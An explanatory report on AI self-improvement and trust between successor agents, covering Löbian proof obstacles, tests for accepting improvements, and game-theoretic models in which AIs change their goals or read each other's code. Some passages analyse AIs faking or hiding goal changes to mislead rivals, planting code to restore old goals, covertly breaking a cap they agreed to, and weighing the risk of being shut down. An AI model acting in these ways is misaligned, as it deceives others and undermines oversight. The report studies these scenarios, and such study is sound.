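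In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares proposed a technique called model polymorphism. Roughly, agents prove their claims for an unspecified level of trust instead of a fixed one, so a parent and its successor can use the same standard. Fallenstein and Kumar applied it in a computer theorem prover in 2015. Their construction assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which goes beyond the standard axioms of set theory. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers their paper.

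Logicians can also construct an endless chain of consistent systems in which each one trusts the next. Agents that use such a chain can fall into the procrastination paradox. Suppose the dam agent's goal is that someone eventually repairs the wall. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either repair the wall or wait because the successor has proved that a later agent will repair it. Because the agent trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that the wall will be repaired either way, and waits. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody repairs the wall, and the systems have proved something false even though they are consistent.

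The most natural response is to accept high probability instead of proof. People trust colleagues, and their own future selves, without proving anything about them. In reply to a summary of its views, MIRI said that the systems it has in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the logical results are still relevant to agents that reason under uncertainty. That seems like a good reason to study the problem, but the theorem applies only to agents that insist on proof. It doesn't show that an agent willing to act on 99% confidence would reject a good successor.

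### What an automatic test can guarantee

Such an agent might test its successor instead. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a test can accept every real improvement and nothing else. They model the agent as a program and the test as an automatic gate that looks at the current program and a proposed replacement, and always stops with a verdict.

They prove that no gate can do this for all programs. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate either accepts a program that is no better or rejects one that is better. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every case. Nor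 does it help to require only that the gate find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains one.

Each half of the requirement is easy to meet on its own. A gate that rejects every change never accepts a bad one. A more useful cautious gate accepts only changes that are proved to be improvements. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design, is a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. For example, to prove that a new program beats one that runs forever, the gate must prove that the old one never stops, and no sound proof system can do this for every such program.

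Moser and colleagues say these worst-case results don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates. The guarantees return if the gate checks a limited number of candidates and runs each for a limited time. The self-referring trick then fails, because a candidate that runs the gate inside itself exceeds the time limit. But the guarantee covers only a candidate's score within that limit.

Suppose there are ten tasks. The original program solves all ten, but too slowly for the test, so its test score is 0. Its successor solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all. The test score rises to 1, while the true score, the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed, falls from 10 to 9. After five such changes, the program solves five tasks quickly and can't solve the other five. Every change passed the gate, yet the true score has fallen to 5. An occasional test with a longer time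 limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend scheduling such tests. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system proposing the changes adapted to the schedule.

### An economic model in which the agent refuses

If an agent can't be sure it can trust a more capable successor, perhaps it shouldn't build one. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) develops this idea with a model in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has without using up any resources. An AI that wants paperclips starts with no strength. If it can use resources to increase its strength, and each increase brings in more resources than it uses, the AI will become the strongest agent and take everything.

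Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that becoming more powerful requires an AI that specialises in power. This specialist wants power, not paperclips. Once it is stronger than its creator, it takes its creator's resources and uses them to get stronger still. Suppose the paperclip AI has enough resources to make 100 paperclips, and the specialist could gather enough for 1,000. The specialist would keep all of those resources for itself, leaving the paperclip AI unable to make any paperclips, so the paperclip AI does better to stay weak and make its 100.

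In the model, the AI will still make some improvements, such as creating research specialists to find better ways of making paperclips, because these specialists have no power to take its resources. The specialists won't create a power specialist either, since they would face the same problem as the AI.

Peter Salib, a law professor, identifies two contested assumptions in this model: that an AI can improve only by creating narrower specialists, and that it cannot solve the alignment problem of making a system pursue the goals its maker intends. An AI might, for example, give the specialist the goal of handing over what it gathers. Gans answers that the specialist could never be certain its work was finished, and since being switched off is irreversible, it might keep gathering power with resources its creator wanted for paperclips. This makes a conflict possible but not inevitable. Gans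 also accepts that the danger returns if an AI can rewrite itself and still hold its later versions to its original goals. He says his paper can't settle whether that is possible, so the refusal is least secure for an agent that rewrites its own code.

### Salib's case for a pause near human level

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without these assumptions. He argues that an AI has the same reasons as people to fear a more capable AI. Giving the successor a copy of its own goal may not help. If the goal is to maximise the paperclips *I* make, the successor would try to maximise the paperclips it makes itself, and so would compete with the original AI.

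Even if the AI trains its successor on the same reward signal, training can instil a goal that was only correlated with reward. Salib cites an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI that had learned to value bending metal into paperclips might train a successor that valued casting them. The successor could make more paperclips and still fail by its parent's goals. The parent can't easily copy its real goals into a new design, because they are spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

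Salib argues that whether an AI pauses depends on the order in which it gains three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so (risk apprehension), and aligning an improved version with its own goals.

| Order in which capabilities emerge | What Salib expects the AI to do | His initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, risk apprehension, alignment | Improve at first, then pause until it solves alignment | Moderate |
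| Self-improvement, alignment, risk apprehension | Improve to the limit without a pause | High |
| Risk apprehension, self-improvement, alignment | Hold off until it solves alignment | Low |
| Risk apprehension, alignment, self-improvement | Hold off until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, risk apprehension, self-improvement | Improve to the limit as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, risk apprehension | Improve to the limit as soon as it can | High |

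Salib's ratings are not entirely consistent. Suppose one AI learns to apprehend risk and then to align, while another learns these in the reverse order, and both learn to improve themselves last. They have the same capabilities when they can first improve themselves, so both should go ahead, yet Salib rates one order low and the other high. His argument depends on whether there is a period in which the AI can improve itself and sees the danger but can't yet remove it.

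Salib thinks such a period is likely because easier abilities tend to emerge before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI needs to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. He argues that to improve itself on purpose, it needs the same knowledge plus expertise in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many ways to build a capable AI, few of which produce an aligned one. People fit this pattern, since most can understand the risk, a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib adds that if alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, people would probably solve it soon, which would also be good news.

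He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". On a Lawfare podcast he put the conclusion more modestly, saying that the danger from recursive self-improvement would be "somewhat lower" than the standard story has it if risk apprehension comes first. (He also argues that AIs could jointly resist improvement, which is a separate claim.)

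### Reasons to improve anyway

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Many critics share this view. Salib's argument holds only when the risks of self-improvement outweigh that benefit, which is true only for some improvements and some agents.

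An agent needs comparatively little trust to move to faster hardware. A program that runs ten times as fast makes choices its slower version could have made with more time, so there is no obvious reason for its goals to change. Salib calls this a limited and low-risk kind of improvement, and says that people might notice an AI building a chip factory. An AI could instead rent more computing power. Salib also suggests that a very fast mind might develop new priorities because it would face different trade-offs from a slow one. This is possible, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse the upgrade than the one he gives against training a new system.

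Making exact copies also avoids retraining. Salib objects that the copies will compete if their goal refers to whoever holds it, and he expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. An AI whose goal is about the world, such as the total number of paperclips, wouldn't have this problem. Even an AI with a goal about itself could run copies for short tasks and delete them afterwards, though it would have to make sure the copies couldn't prevent this.

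A successor may also be harder to check when the agent's goal is complicated. An agent that wants only paperclips can test its successor against a simple standard, while one that cares about human welfare has to check many things that are hard to define. If so, caution would hold back agents with simple goals less, and people might have more to fear from them. But simple goals may not make trained systems easier to check, because a goal that is simple to state may still be hard to find among billions of parameters.

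Even an agent that sees the danger may accept it. The paperclip AI can make 100 paperclips as it is, 1,000 with a loyal successor and, we assume, none with a disloyal one. If the probability of loyalty is p, building the successor yields 1,000p paperclips on average, so the AI should build it when p exceeds 10%. If the AI also expects a 50% chance of being shut down before it makes anything, staying as it is yields only 50 on average, and the threshold falls to 5%. Without that risk, an AI that could already make 900 would need p to exceed 90%. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for an agent that is secure and has little left to gain, but a new AI near human level may be at risk of shutdown and have much to gain.

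AI systems already help build other AI systems. Moser and colleagues describe agents that write code and propose changes to their own components. They also describe research pipelines in which one language model generates ideas and runs experiments while a second model or a fixed rubric reviews the results. In a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026), Jeremy Howard criticised the AI company Anthropic for using its top model for frontier AI research.

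This is only weak evidence against Salib's prediction, which concerns AIs that decide for themselves whether to improve. He reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could readily explain the risk, including the risk that one AI poses to another, and AI systems have evidently taken part in the work anyway. But people direct that work, and a system that writes training code on request has not necessarily weighed its own goals against those of the model it is helping to build. Salib also expected that people might push capabilities past human level themselves.

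## Modelling several agents that each choose their own goals

An agent may have trouble trusting its successor even when there are no other agents. Rivals add a different problem, because they respond to how the agent has changed itself. The forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* treats the two problems as one, since in both cases an agent has to predict something about as complicated as itself. We can study the rivals' responses separately by assuming that every agent gets exactly the successor it chose.

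### The modification game

A modification game for two agents starts from an ordinary game, in which agent i chooses an action xᵢ and gets a payoff Πᵢ(x₁, x₂). This true payoff measures success by the agent's original goals. Before acting, each agent chooses a type tᵢ, which sets its successor's goals, and the successor then chooses xᵢ to maximise Uᵢ(x₁, x₂, tᵢ). Type 0 is the unchanged agent, for which Uᵢ equals Πᵢ. In the basic version, each successor can see the other's type.

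The solution works backwards from the last stage:

1. For each pair of types, find the Nash equilibrium that the two successors will play.
2. Work out each agent's true payoff in that equilibrium, and call it Fᵢ(t₁, t₂).
3. Find the equilibrium of the game in which the original agents choose t₁ and t₂ and receive F₁ and F₂.

F has to come from Π, not U. Otherwise an agent could seem to gain just by adopting a goal that is easy to satisfy, as the hedonistic chess program did.

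*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) calls the game in step 3 the "types game". It uses the game to study evolution, where nobody chooses a type and the types with higher true payoffs become more common. F is calculated the same way whether types evolve or are chosen. The paper assumes that the game between any two types has exactly one equilibrium. If there were several, an agent could not predict the effect of changing its type without a theory of which equilibrium its successor would end up in.

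### Two producers that can change what they want

In the 1980s, economists developed a model of this kind called strategic delegation. A firm's owner wants profit but can pay a manager to pursue something else. The owner corresponds to the original agent and the manager to its successor. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, showed that such delegation can be a dominant strategy, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out how far owners would shift their managers' goals away from profit.

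Suppose two producers make the same good in quantities q₁ and q₂, and the price minus the unit cost is 30 − q₁ − q₂. Each can rewrite itself to act as if its unit cost were lower by t, which is equivalent to maximizing its profit plus t for every unit it makes.

1. Producer 1's successor maximises q₁(30 + t₁ − q₁ − q₂). Its best reply to the other's output is q₁ = (30 + t₁ − q₂)/2.
2. Combining this with the matching equation for producer 2 gives q₁ = (30 + 2t₁ − t₂)/3. Price minus cost is then (30 − t₁ − t₂)/3.
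3. Producer 1's true profit is the product of the two, (30 − t₁ − t₂)(30 + 2t₁ − t₂)/9.
4. For a given t₂, this profit is highest when t₁ = (30 − t₂)/4.

If neither producer changes its goal, each makes 10 units and earns 100. If only producer 1 can change its goal, it chooses t₁ = 7.5 and makes 15 units, while producer 2 cuts back to 7.5 units. Producer 1 then earns 112.5 and producer 2 earns 56.25. If both can change their goals, each chooses t = 6, which is the best reply to the other's choice of 6. Each then makes 12 units and earns 72.

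With only two options, no change and t = 6, the true profits form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B keeps its goal | B changes (t = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its goal** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| **A changes (t = 6)** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

Changing is a dominant strategy here, although these figures count only profit, which is what each agent originally wanted. If the agents can choose any t, neither has a dominant strategy, because the best t depends on the rival's, but both still end up at 6. An agent that expects its rival's t to lie between 0 and 7.5 does best with a t between 5.625 and 7.5. The rival can reason the same way, and repeating the argument narrows the range to 6.

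Fershtman and Judd get the same outcome by letting owners pay managers for a mix of profit and sales revenue. With a unit cost of 10, each owner in this example would put a weight of 0.4 on profit and 0.6 on revenue, so the manager would treat the unit cost as if it were 4.

### Where the gain comes from

The modified producer earns 112.5 by raising its output from 10 units to 15, because the rival cuts its own output from 10 to 7.5. If the rival kept making 10 units, the producer would earn only 75. An unchanged producer couldn't get the same result by announcing that it would make 15 units, because the rival would know that once it had cut its output, the producer would earn the most by making 11.25. The new goal makes the higher output credible because the successor wants to produce it.

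Heifetz and colleagues separate these two effects in general terms. A new disposition affects an agent's payoff directly, through its own actions, and indirectly, through the actions of others. A slight bias directly lowers the payoff by only a negligible amount, because the agent was already taking its best action and small departures from it hardly change the payoff. The indirect effect may be much larger. In a companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), they show that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the agent that has it.

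That strongly supports the claim that agents with rivals have a motive to change. It doesn't show that the motive is large, or that they all lose when they all act on it.

### Changes that rivals cannot see

The indirect effect disappears if the rival doesn't know about the change. Suppose the rival makes 10 units because it believes nothing has changed. A producer with t = 7.5 then makes 13.75 units and earns about 86, less than the 100 it earned before. In general, a producer with a hidden t earns 100 − t²/4, so it does best not to change.

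The producer would do even better by faking the change. If the rival wrongly believes that t is 7.5 and cuts its output to 7.5, an unchanged producer can make 11.25 units and earn about 126.6, compared with 112.5 from a real change. The rival therefore has reason to be suspicious, and Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. They also consider a subtler trick, in which an AGI really changes its goals but hides a virus near its code that will later restore the old ones. The changed AGI wouldn't want to be restored, so it would use resources to search for anything its earlier self might have planted.

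Partial visibility can be enough to make a change worthwhile. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of seeing the change and otherwise assumes there was none, and the producer knows whether the rival saw it. The best t is then about 3.5, and average profit rises to about 102.9. *What to maximize if you must* also finds that agents who maximise their true payoffs do not necessarily prevail when preferences are only imperfectly observed.

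Rivals can also learn from behaviour. If each producer responds to what the other did last time, the rival facing 13.75 units will next make about 8.1, and the changed producer's profit will rise to about 112. Fershtman and Judd similarly argue that managers would eventually learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings. Miller and colleagues think an AGI's actions would reveal its goals unless it accepted some loss to disguise them. AGIs could also show each other their code, or let a trusted program inspect it and report only the goals.

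Even a change that other agents can see can leave an agent worse off. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If attackers know the AGI may lie, they can't learn which it is, so they only raid the surrounding fields. If they know it can't lie, they expect it to announce a strong castle, so they infer from its silence that the castle is weak and take it. Suppose the AGI loses 10 units of utility from a raid and 100 from losing the castle. It then loses 10 if attackers know it may lie, and 50 on average if they know it can't.

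### Games in which the changed agents all do better

Fershtman and Judd's result reverses when firms choose prices and sell products that are similar but not identical. Suppose a firm whose price is m above cost sells 12 − m + 0.8n units, where n is its rival's price minus cost. Two firms that haven't changed their goals each set m at 10, sell 10 units and earn 100.

Each firm may now rewrite itself to act as if its unit cost were *higher*. If only one firm does so, its best increase is about 4.0. It then raises its price, and the rival raises its own in response. The changed firm earns about 103.8 and the rival about 119.7. If both change, each by about 4.4, they earn about 126.4 each. Neither would want to undo its change, and both do better by their original goals. Customers, who are not players in this game, pay more.

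When an agent changes its own goals, whether this hurts or helps the other agents depends on how their actions interact. Heifetz and colleagues derive the direction of the equilibrium bias from this interaction. For small changes in a symmetric game, an agent gains only if its change moves the rival's action in its favour. Outputs are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one producer makes more, the other wants to make less. A producer that wants its rival to make less must therefore make more itself, which hurts the rival. Prices are strategic complements, meaning that when one firm charges more, the other wants to as well. A firm that wants its rival to charge more must therefore raise its own price, which helps the rival.

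Researchers on evolving preferences have found a similar pattern in agents that can change only how much they care about each other's payoffs. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, reviews a model in which spite is stable when each agent's action harms the other, and two spiteful agents both do worse than two selfish ones. When each agent's action helps the other, altruism is stable, and two altruistic agents both do better than two selfish ones.

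Whether self-modification hurts others more than it helps the agent therefore depends on the situation. The assumption that it does may hold when agents compete over a fixed resource, but competition alone does not guarantee it.

### What the agents are able to become

The size of the loss also depends on which changes are available. DiGiovanni and colleagues review a model that, with suitable numbers, is the same output game, except that each producer chooses a weight to put on its rival's profit. The stable weight is −1/3, so each gives up some of its own profit to reduce the other's. Each makes 11.25 units and earns about 84.4, more than the 72 it earns when both act as if their costs were lower.

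Spiteful producers lose less because each yields less to its rival. Suppose each producer cuts its output by r units for every extra unit the other makes. If each has chosen the type that best serves its original goal, each makes 30/(3 − r) units. Producers that act as if their costs were lower have r = 1/2 and make 12 units each. Spiteful producers have r = 1/3 and make 11.25 each. Producers that bind themselves to a fixed output have r = 0. Neither gains from being aggressive, because its rival won't cut output in response, so each makes 10 units and earns a profit of 100.

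Fershtman and Judd recognise this difficulty. If owners can order their managers to produce a fixed quantity, the original outcome of 100 each is again an equilibrium. The outcome of 72 each is still an equilibrium too, because an owner whose rival has t = 6 does exactly as well by fixing output at 12 as by choosing t = 6. Fershtman and Judd think owners would settle on the equilibrium that pays them more.

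They answer that fixed quantities work badly in an uncertain market. Suppose the 30 in the example will instead be either 20 or 40, with equal probability, and only the successor will learn which. Against a rival fixed at 10 units, an agent that also fixes its output at 10 earns 100 on average. An agent that keeps its original goal and waits can make 5 units if the number is 20 and 15 if it is 40, earning 125 on average. So agents have reason to stay flexible, but a rival can push a flexible agent into cutting its output.

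DiGiovanni and colleagues reach a related conclusion about evolution. Once they allow agents that always take the same action, spite and altruism are no longer uniquely stable. If complex thinking also has a cost and there is only one game to play, the stable strategy is simply to take the action from the original game's equilibrium. But an agent that plays many different games must then store a separate action for each. When the cost of storing them is high enough, the simulated populations settle on agents that maximise a spiteful or altruistic utility function. A general-purpose AI system would presumably resemble this case more than the single-game one. (A disposition may also depend on what the other agent is, as when programs read each other's code.)

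### Changing again after the first change

The delegation model stops after one change. The following extension is this report's own illustration, not a result from Fershtman and Judd. Suppose the producers with t = 6 can change again before they produce anything, and each now judges by its new goal without foreseeing any later rounds. With a bonus of 6 per unit, each acts as if price minus cost were 36 − q₁ − q₂, which is the original game with 36 in place of 30. The equilibrium change in the original game was a fifth of 30, so each now adds a fifth of 36, or 7.2. This raises the 36 to 43.2, and in the next round each adds 8.64.

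| Rounds of change | Total t | Output of each | Price minus cost | True profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 14.4 | 1.2 | 17.28 |
| 3 | 21.84 | 17.28 | −4.56 | About −79 |

In each round, both agents also end up worse off by the goals they had when the round began. At the start of round two, each values the outcome without further changes at 144. Each would expect 162 if it alone could change its goals, but both change theirs and each gets 103.68. By round three they are selling below cost. An agent with the original goal would rather close down and earn nothing, but the successors keep producing because they value output itself.

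A lock that prevents any change after round one would stop the decline in profit at 72. So would a less rigid lock proposed by Miller and colleagues, in which the agent gives itself an enormous disutility from any later change that would make it worse off by its first utility function. When the rival has t = 6, t = 6 is also the agent's best choice by its original goal, so any further change would make it worse off. The lock would also stop a producer from returning to t = 0 on its own, since this would lower its profit from 72 to 64.

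The less rigid lock has a drawback for agents that change their goals to win allies. A thumbtack maximiser may not trust a paperclip maximiser that has adopted an interest in thumbtacks if the lock would let the paperclip maximiser drop that interest whenever doing so produced more paperclips.

Foresight reduces the loss from repeated changes but does not remove it. Suppose there are two rounds, and each original agent can predict how its successor will choose. Each makes a change of only about 2.1 in round one, knowing that its successor will go further. The total change reaches about 8.6, and each agent earns about 55.1, which is much more than the 17.28 earned by agents without foresight but less than 72.

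The formula 30/(3 − r) shows why another round still lowers profit. A rival that can change again before producing will react more strongly to an agent's earlier choice, so r rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With three rounds r is 3/4, and with k rounds it is k/(k + 1). Each agent's profit is then 900(k + 1)/(2k + 3)², which gives 72, 55.1 and 44.4 for one, two and three rounds. As the number of rounds grows, profit approaches zero but never becomes negative.

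Agents with foresight would also want the lock. Suppose that two rounds are available and that, before choosing its goals, each agent decides in full view whether its round-one choice will be final:

| | B locks | B stays free to change |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks** | 72, 72 | 75, 50 |
| **A stays free to change** | 50, 75 | 55.1, 55.1 |

Locking is a dominant strategy. An agent that locks alone takes t = 10, and its rival's best reply is 5. So if a visible and irreversible lock exists, selfish agents with foresight will use it and stop at 72 without any agreement. Step 5 of the argument, in which further rounds deepen the loss, therefore holds only if agents lack foresight or such a lock. The 75 and 50 in the table also show why agents might race to lock first.

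### AIs that give up their goals to compete

Miller and colleagues describe a hyper-competitive environment in which p, the fraction of weight an AGI gives to influencing others, approaches one. In their example, each AGI meets a randomly chosen partner every day to play a game that includes a prisoner's dilemma. The two can reliably cooperate only if each uses its goals to signal that it is willing to cooperate if the other does.

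Miller and colleagues compare the AGIs' sacrifice of their goals with a story that one of them tells his game theory students. A wizard destroys the food of a starving city and offers to free 70% of the inhabitants from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves most. If the survivors had mutilated themselves only slightly, some of those about to starve would have mutilated themselves a little more to take their place. So nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to death.

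Unlike a producer, whose change hurts its rival directly, an AGI that becomes trustworthy helps its partner. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, two AGIs that have both changed get 2 each instead of 1. If each spends a fraction 1 − p of its resources on its original goals, those goals receive 2(1 − p), which is more than 1 as long as p is below one half. A modest change of goals could therefore leave every AGI better off, and the damage comes only when competition pushes p above one half.

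Ordinary competition might not push p close to one. Suppose n agents share a fixed stock of resources in proportion to their values of p, and again spend a fraction 1 − p on their original goals. If each chooses the p that best serves those goals, the equilibrium is p = (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is one third for two agents and just under one half for a very large number. With a stock of 100, two agents each put about 33 into their original goals, when they could still have put in nearly 50 if both had kept p equally tiny. They don't raise p further because the extra resources would no longer make up for the weight taken from their original goals.

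The assumption that a slight disadvantage is fatal drives p towards one. An AGI that dies does nothing more for its original goals, so even by those goals it is better to survive with 1% of the weight on them than to die. If every other AGI has p = 0.9, it needs at least 0.9, and a little more would make it safer. With that assumption, Miller and colleagues' argument fits the modification game. Each AGI has good reason to give up more of its goals, but all would do better under a binding limit.

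Having many competitors does not by itself push agents far from their original goals. Fershtman and Judd prove that as the number of firms grows, managers' incentives return to pure profit maximisation. In the worked example, ten producers would each choose a t of about 2.7 instead of 6, because competition leaves little profit to fight over. Even these smaller changes cut each producer's profit from about 7.4 to about 0.9. Miller and colleagues' AGIs compete for survival, a stake that, unlike profit, doesn't shrink as competitors arrive.

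The ability to rewrite themselves can also harm agents that don't use it. Miller and colleagues point out that if everyone knows an AGI could make itself honest, others will take its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty. An agent that doesn't change is then worse off than it would have been if no agent could change.

Miller and colleagues say only that AGIs might converge on a single utility function. In one of their examples, an aggressive AGI does well against a passive one, but two aggressive AGIs waste their resources fighting. The equilibrium then contains both kinds, and which kind of goal is best depends on the goals the others have. They also think an AGI that began by wanting paperclips would probably keep some weight on them, since it would have allowed only changes it expected to produce more paperclips. In the story that opens their paper, an AGI with vast resources has only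 a small weight left on paperclips but still devotes an enormous amount to them.

They are also unsure whether the AGIs would fail to coordinate. An agreement to cap p would put them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with each fearing that the others would cheat. An AGI gains from changing its goals only if someone else can see the change, and this visibility would help to enforce the cap. But the change might be visible to only one neighbour. A paperclip maximiser might promise everyone to keep at least half its weight on paperclips, then go below half in a way that only the neighbour it wanted to influence could observe.

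## Can agents that read each other's code avoid the bad outcome?

In the modification games so far, each agent chose new goals, and its successor pursued them no matter what kind of agent it met. An agent that can rewrite itself can instead become one that cooperates only with agents that have made the same kind of change. If all the agents do this and can read each other's code, they can escape mutual defection without an outside enforcer.

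### Cooperating only with a copy

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs those actions have in the ordinary game. For an agent that rewrites itself, submitting a program means choosing a successor. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium of a program game.

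The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two economists described it in the 1980s, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

In the first prisoner's dilemma above, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player that submits any other program makes the opposing CliqueBot defect, so it gets at most 1. Both players submitting CliqueBot is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once and defection is the dominant action.

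The case for defecting depended on A's choice having no effect on B's action. In the program game, A's choice of program affects what B's program does after reading it, though not which program B submits. This effect is causal, so even an agent that follows CDT has good reason to submit CliqueBot if it expects the other player to do so. Step 3 of the argument then fails, because it is no longer true that each agent gains by making the harmful change whatever the others do.

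However, two versions of CliqueBot that differ by one variable name will defect against each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two AI-managed charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. The funds are in a prisoner's dilemma. Their programs may contain code for their own causes, in which case a test for exact copies would fail. Agents that keep improving themselves have the same problem, because an upgrade to only one of them would end the cooperation.

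### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program would base its choice on what its opponent does rather than how the opponent's code is written. Barasz and colleagues analyse one called FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

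When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Löb's theorem determines what they do. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. As before, □ means "is provable", here in PA.

1. By its code, the first FairBot cooperates if B is provable, so □B → A. Similarly, □A → B. PA can prove both statements by examining the code.
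2. Together, these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. PA has now proved that if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both FairBots cooperate. The same theorem stopped a parent agent from approving its equal, because the parent could not independently establish that a provably safe action is safe. The FairBots can establish that they will cooperate if their cooperation is provable, because their code makes them cooperate when they find a proof.

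The two FairBots can use different programming languages, and even somewhat different axioms. But FairBot as defined can't be built, because no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. A working version must give up after checking all proofs up to some length k. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) adapts Löb's theorem to such limits. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that two of these bounded FairBots cooperate when k is large enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell put the question to about 100 computer science students and faculty at several talks, and around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would end without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

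The outcome also depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. Critch and colleagues study a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though it sounds kinder than FairBot. By the same reasoning as before, each copy finds a proof that the other will defect and so defects itself, which makes the proofs' conclusions true.

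FairBot has a weakness of its own. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could safely have got 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates: that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot, and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. These are the payoffs to the program in each row against the program in each column:

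| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Against these five opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than DefectBot, so an agent risks nothing by adopting it before the others do. This doesn't hold against every possible opponent, because someone could write a program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues found no useful sense in which any of their programs is best overall.

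PrudentBot's second proof needs a stronger system than PA. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot's search fails, which means that PA contains no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. This holds only if PA is consistent, which PA itself can't prove. PrudentBot therefore runs the second search in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

The difficulty returns when proofs have a length limit. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues used a computer proof checker to work out how such programs play against each other. They found that whether a length-limited PrudentBot cooperates with itself, or with FairBot, depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain consistency proofs must be.

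### Cooperating by simulation

An agent could also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's program. If both agents try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, and neither finishes. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program called the ε-grounded FairBot that uses randomness to break this loop. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's response to it and copies the result.

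Suppose two of these programs meet and ε is 1%. Each starts a chain of simulations that contains 100 program runs on average. Eventually one run cooperates without simulating, and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate. If a player submits DefectBot instead, its opponent cooperates only 1% of the time, so the player gets 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02 on average, compared with 2 for submitting the same program as its opponent. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε up to one half.

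*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulating program also cooperates with FairBot, which looks for proofs instead. It cooperates with PrudentBot too, if PrudentBot is changed slightly. Because the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time, PrudentBot must accept proof that an opponent defects against DefectBot with 99% probability. So agents that become conditional cooperators don't all have to choose the same design, although CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

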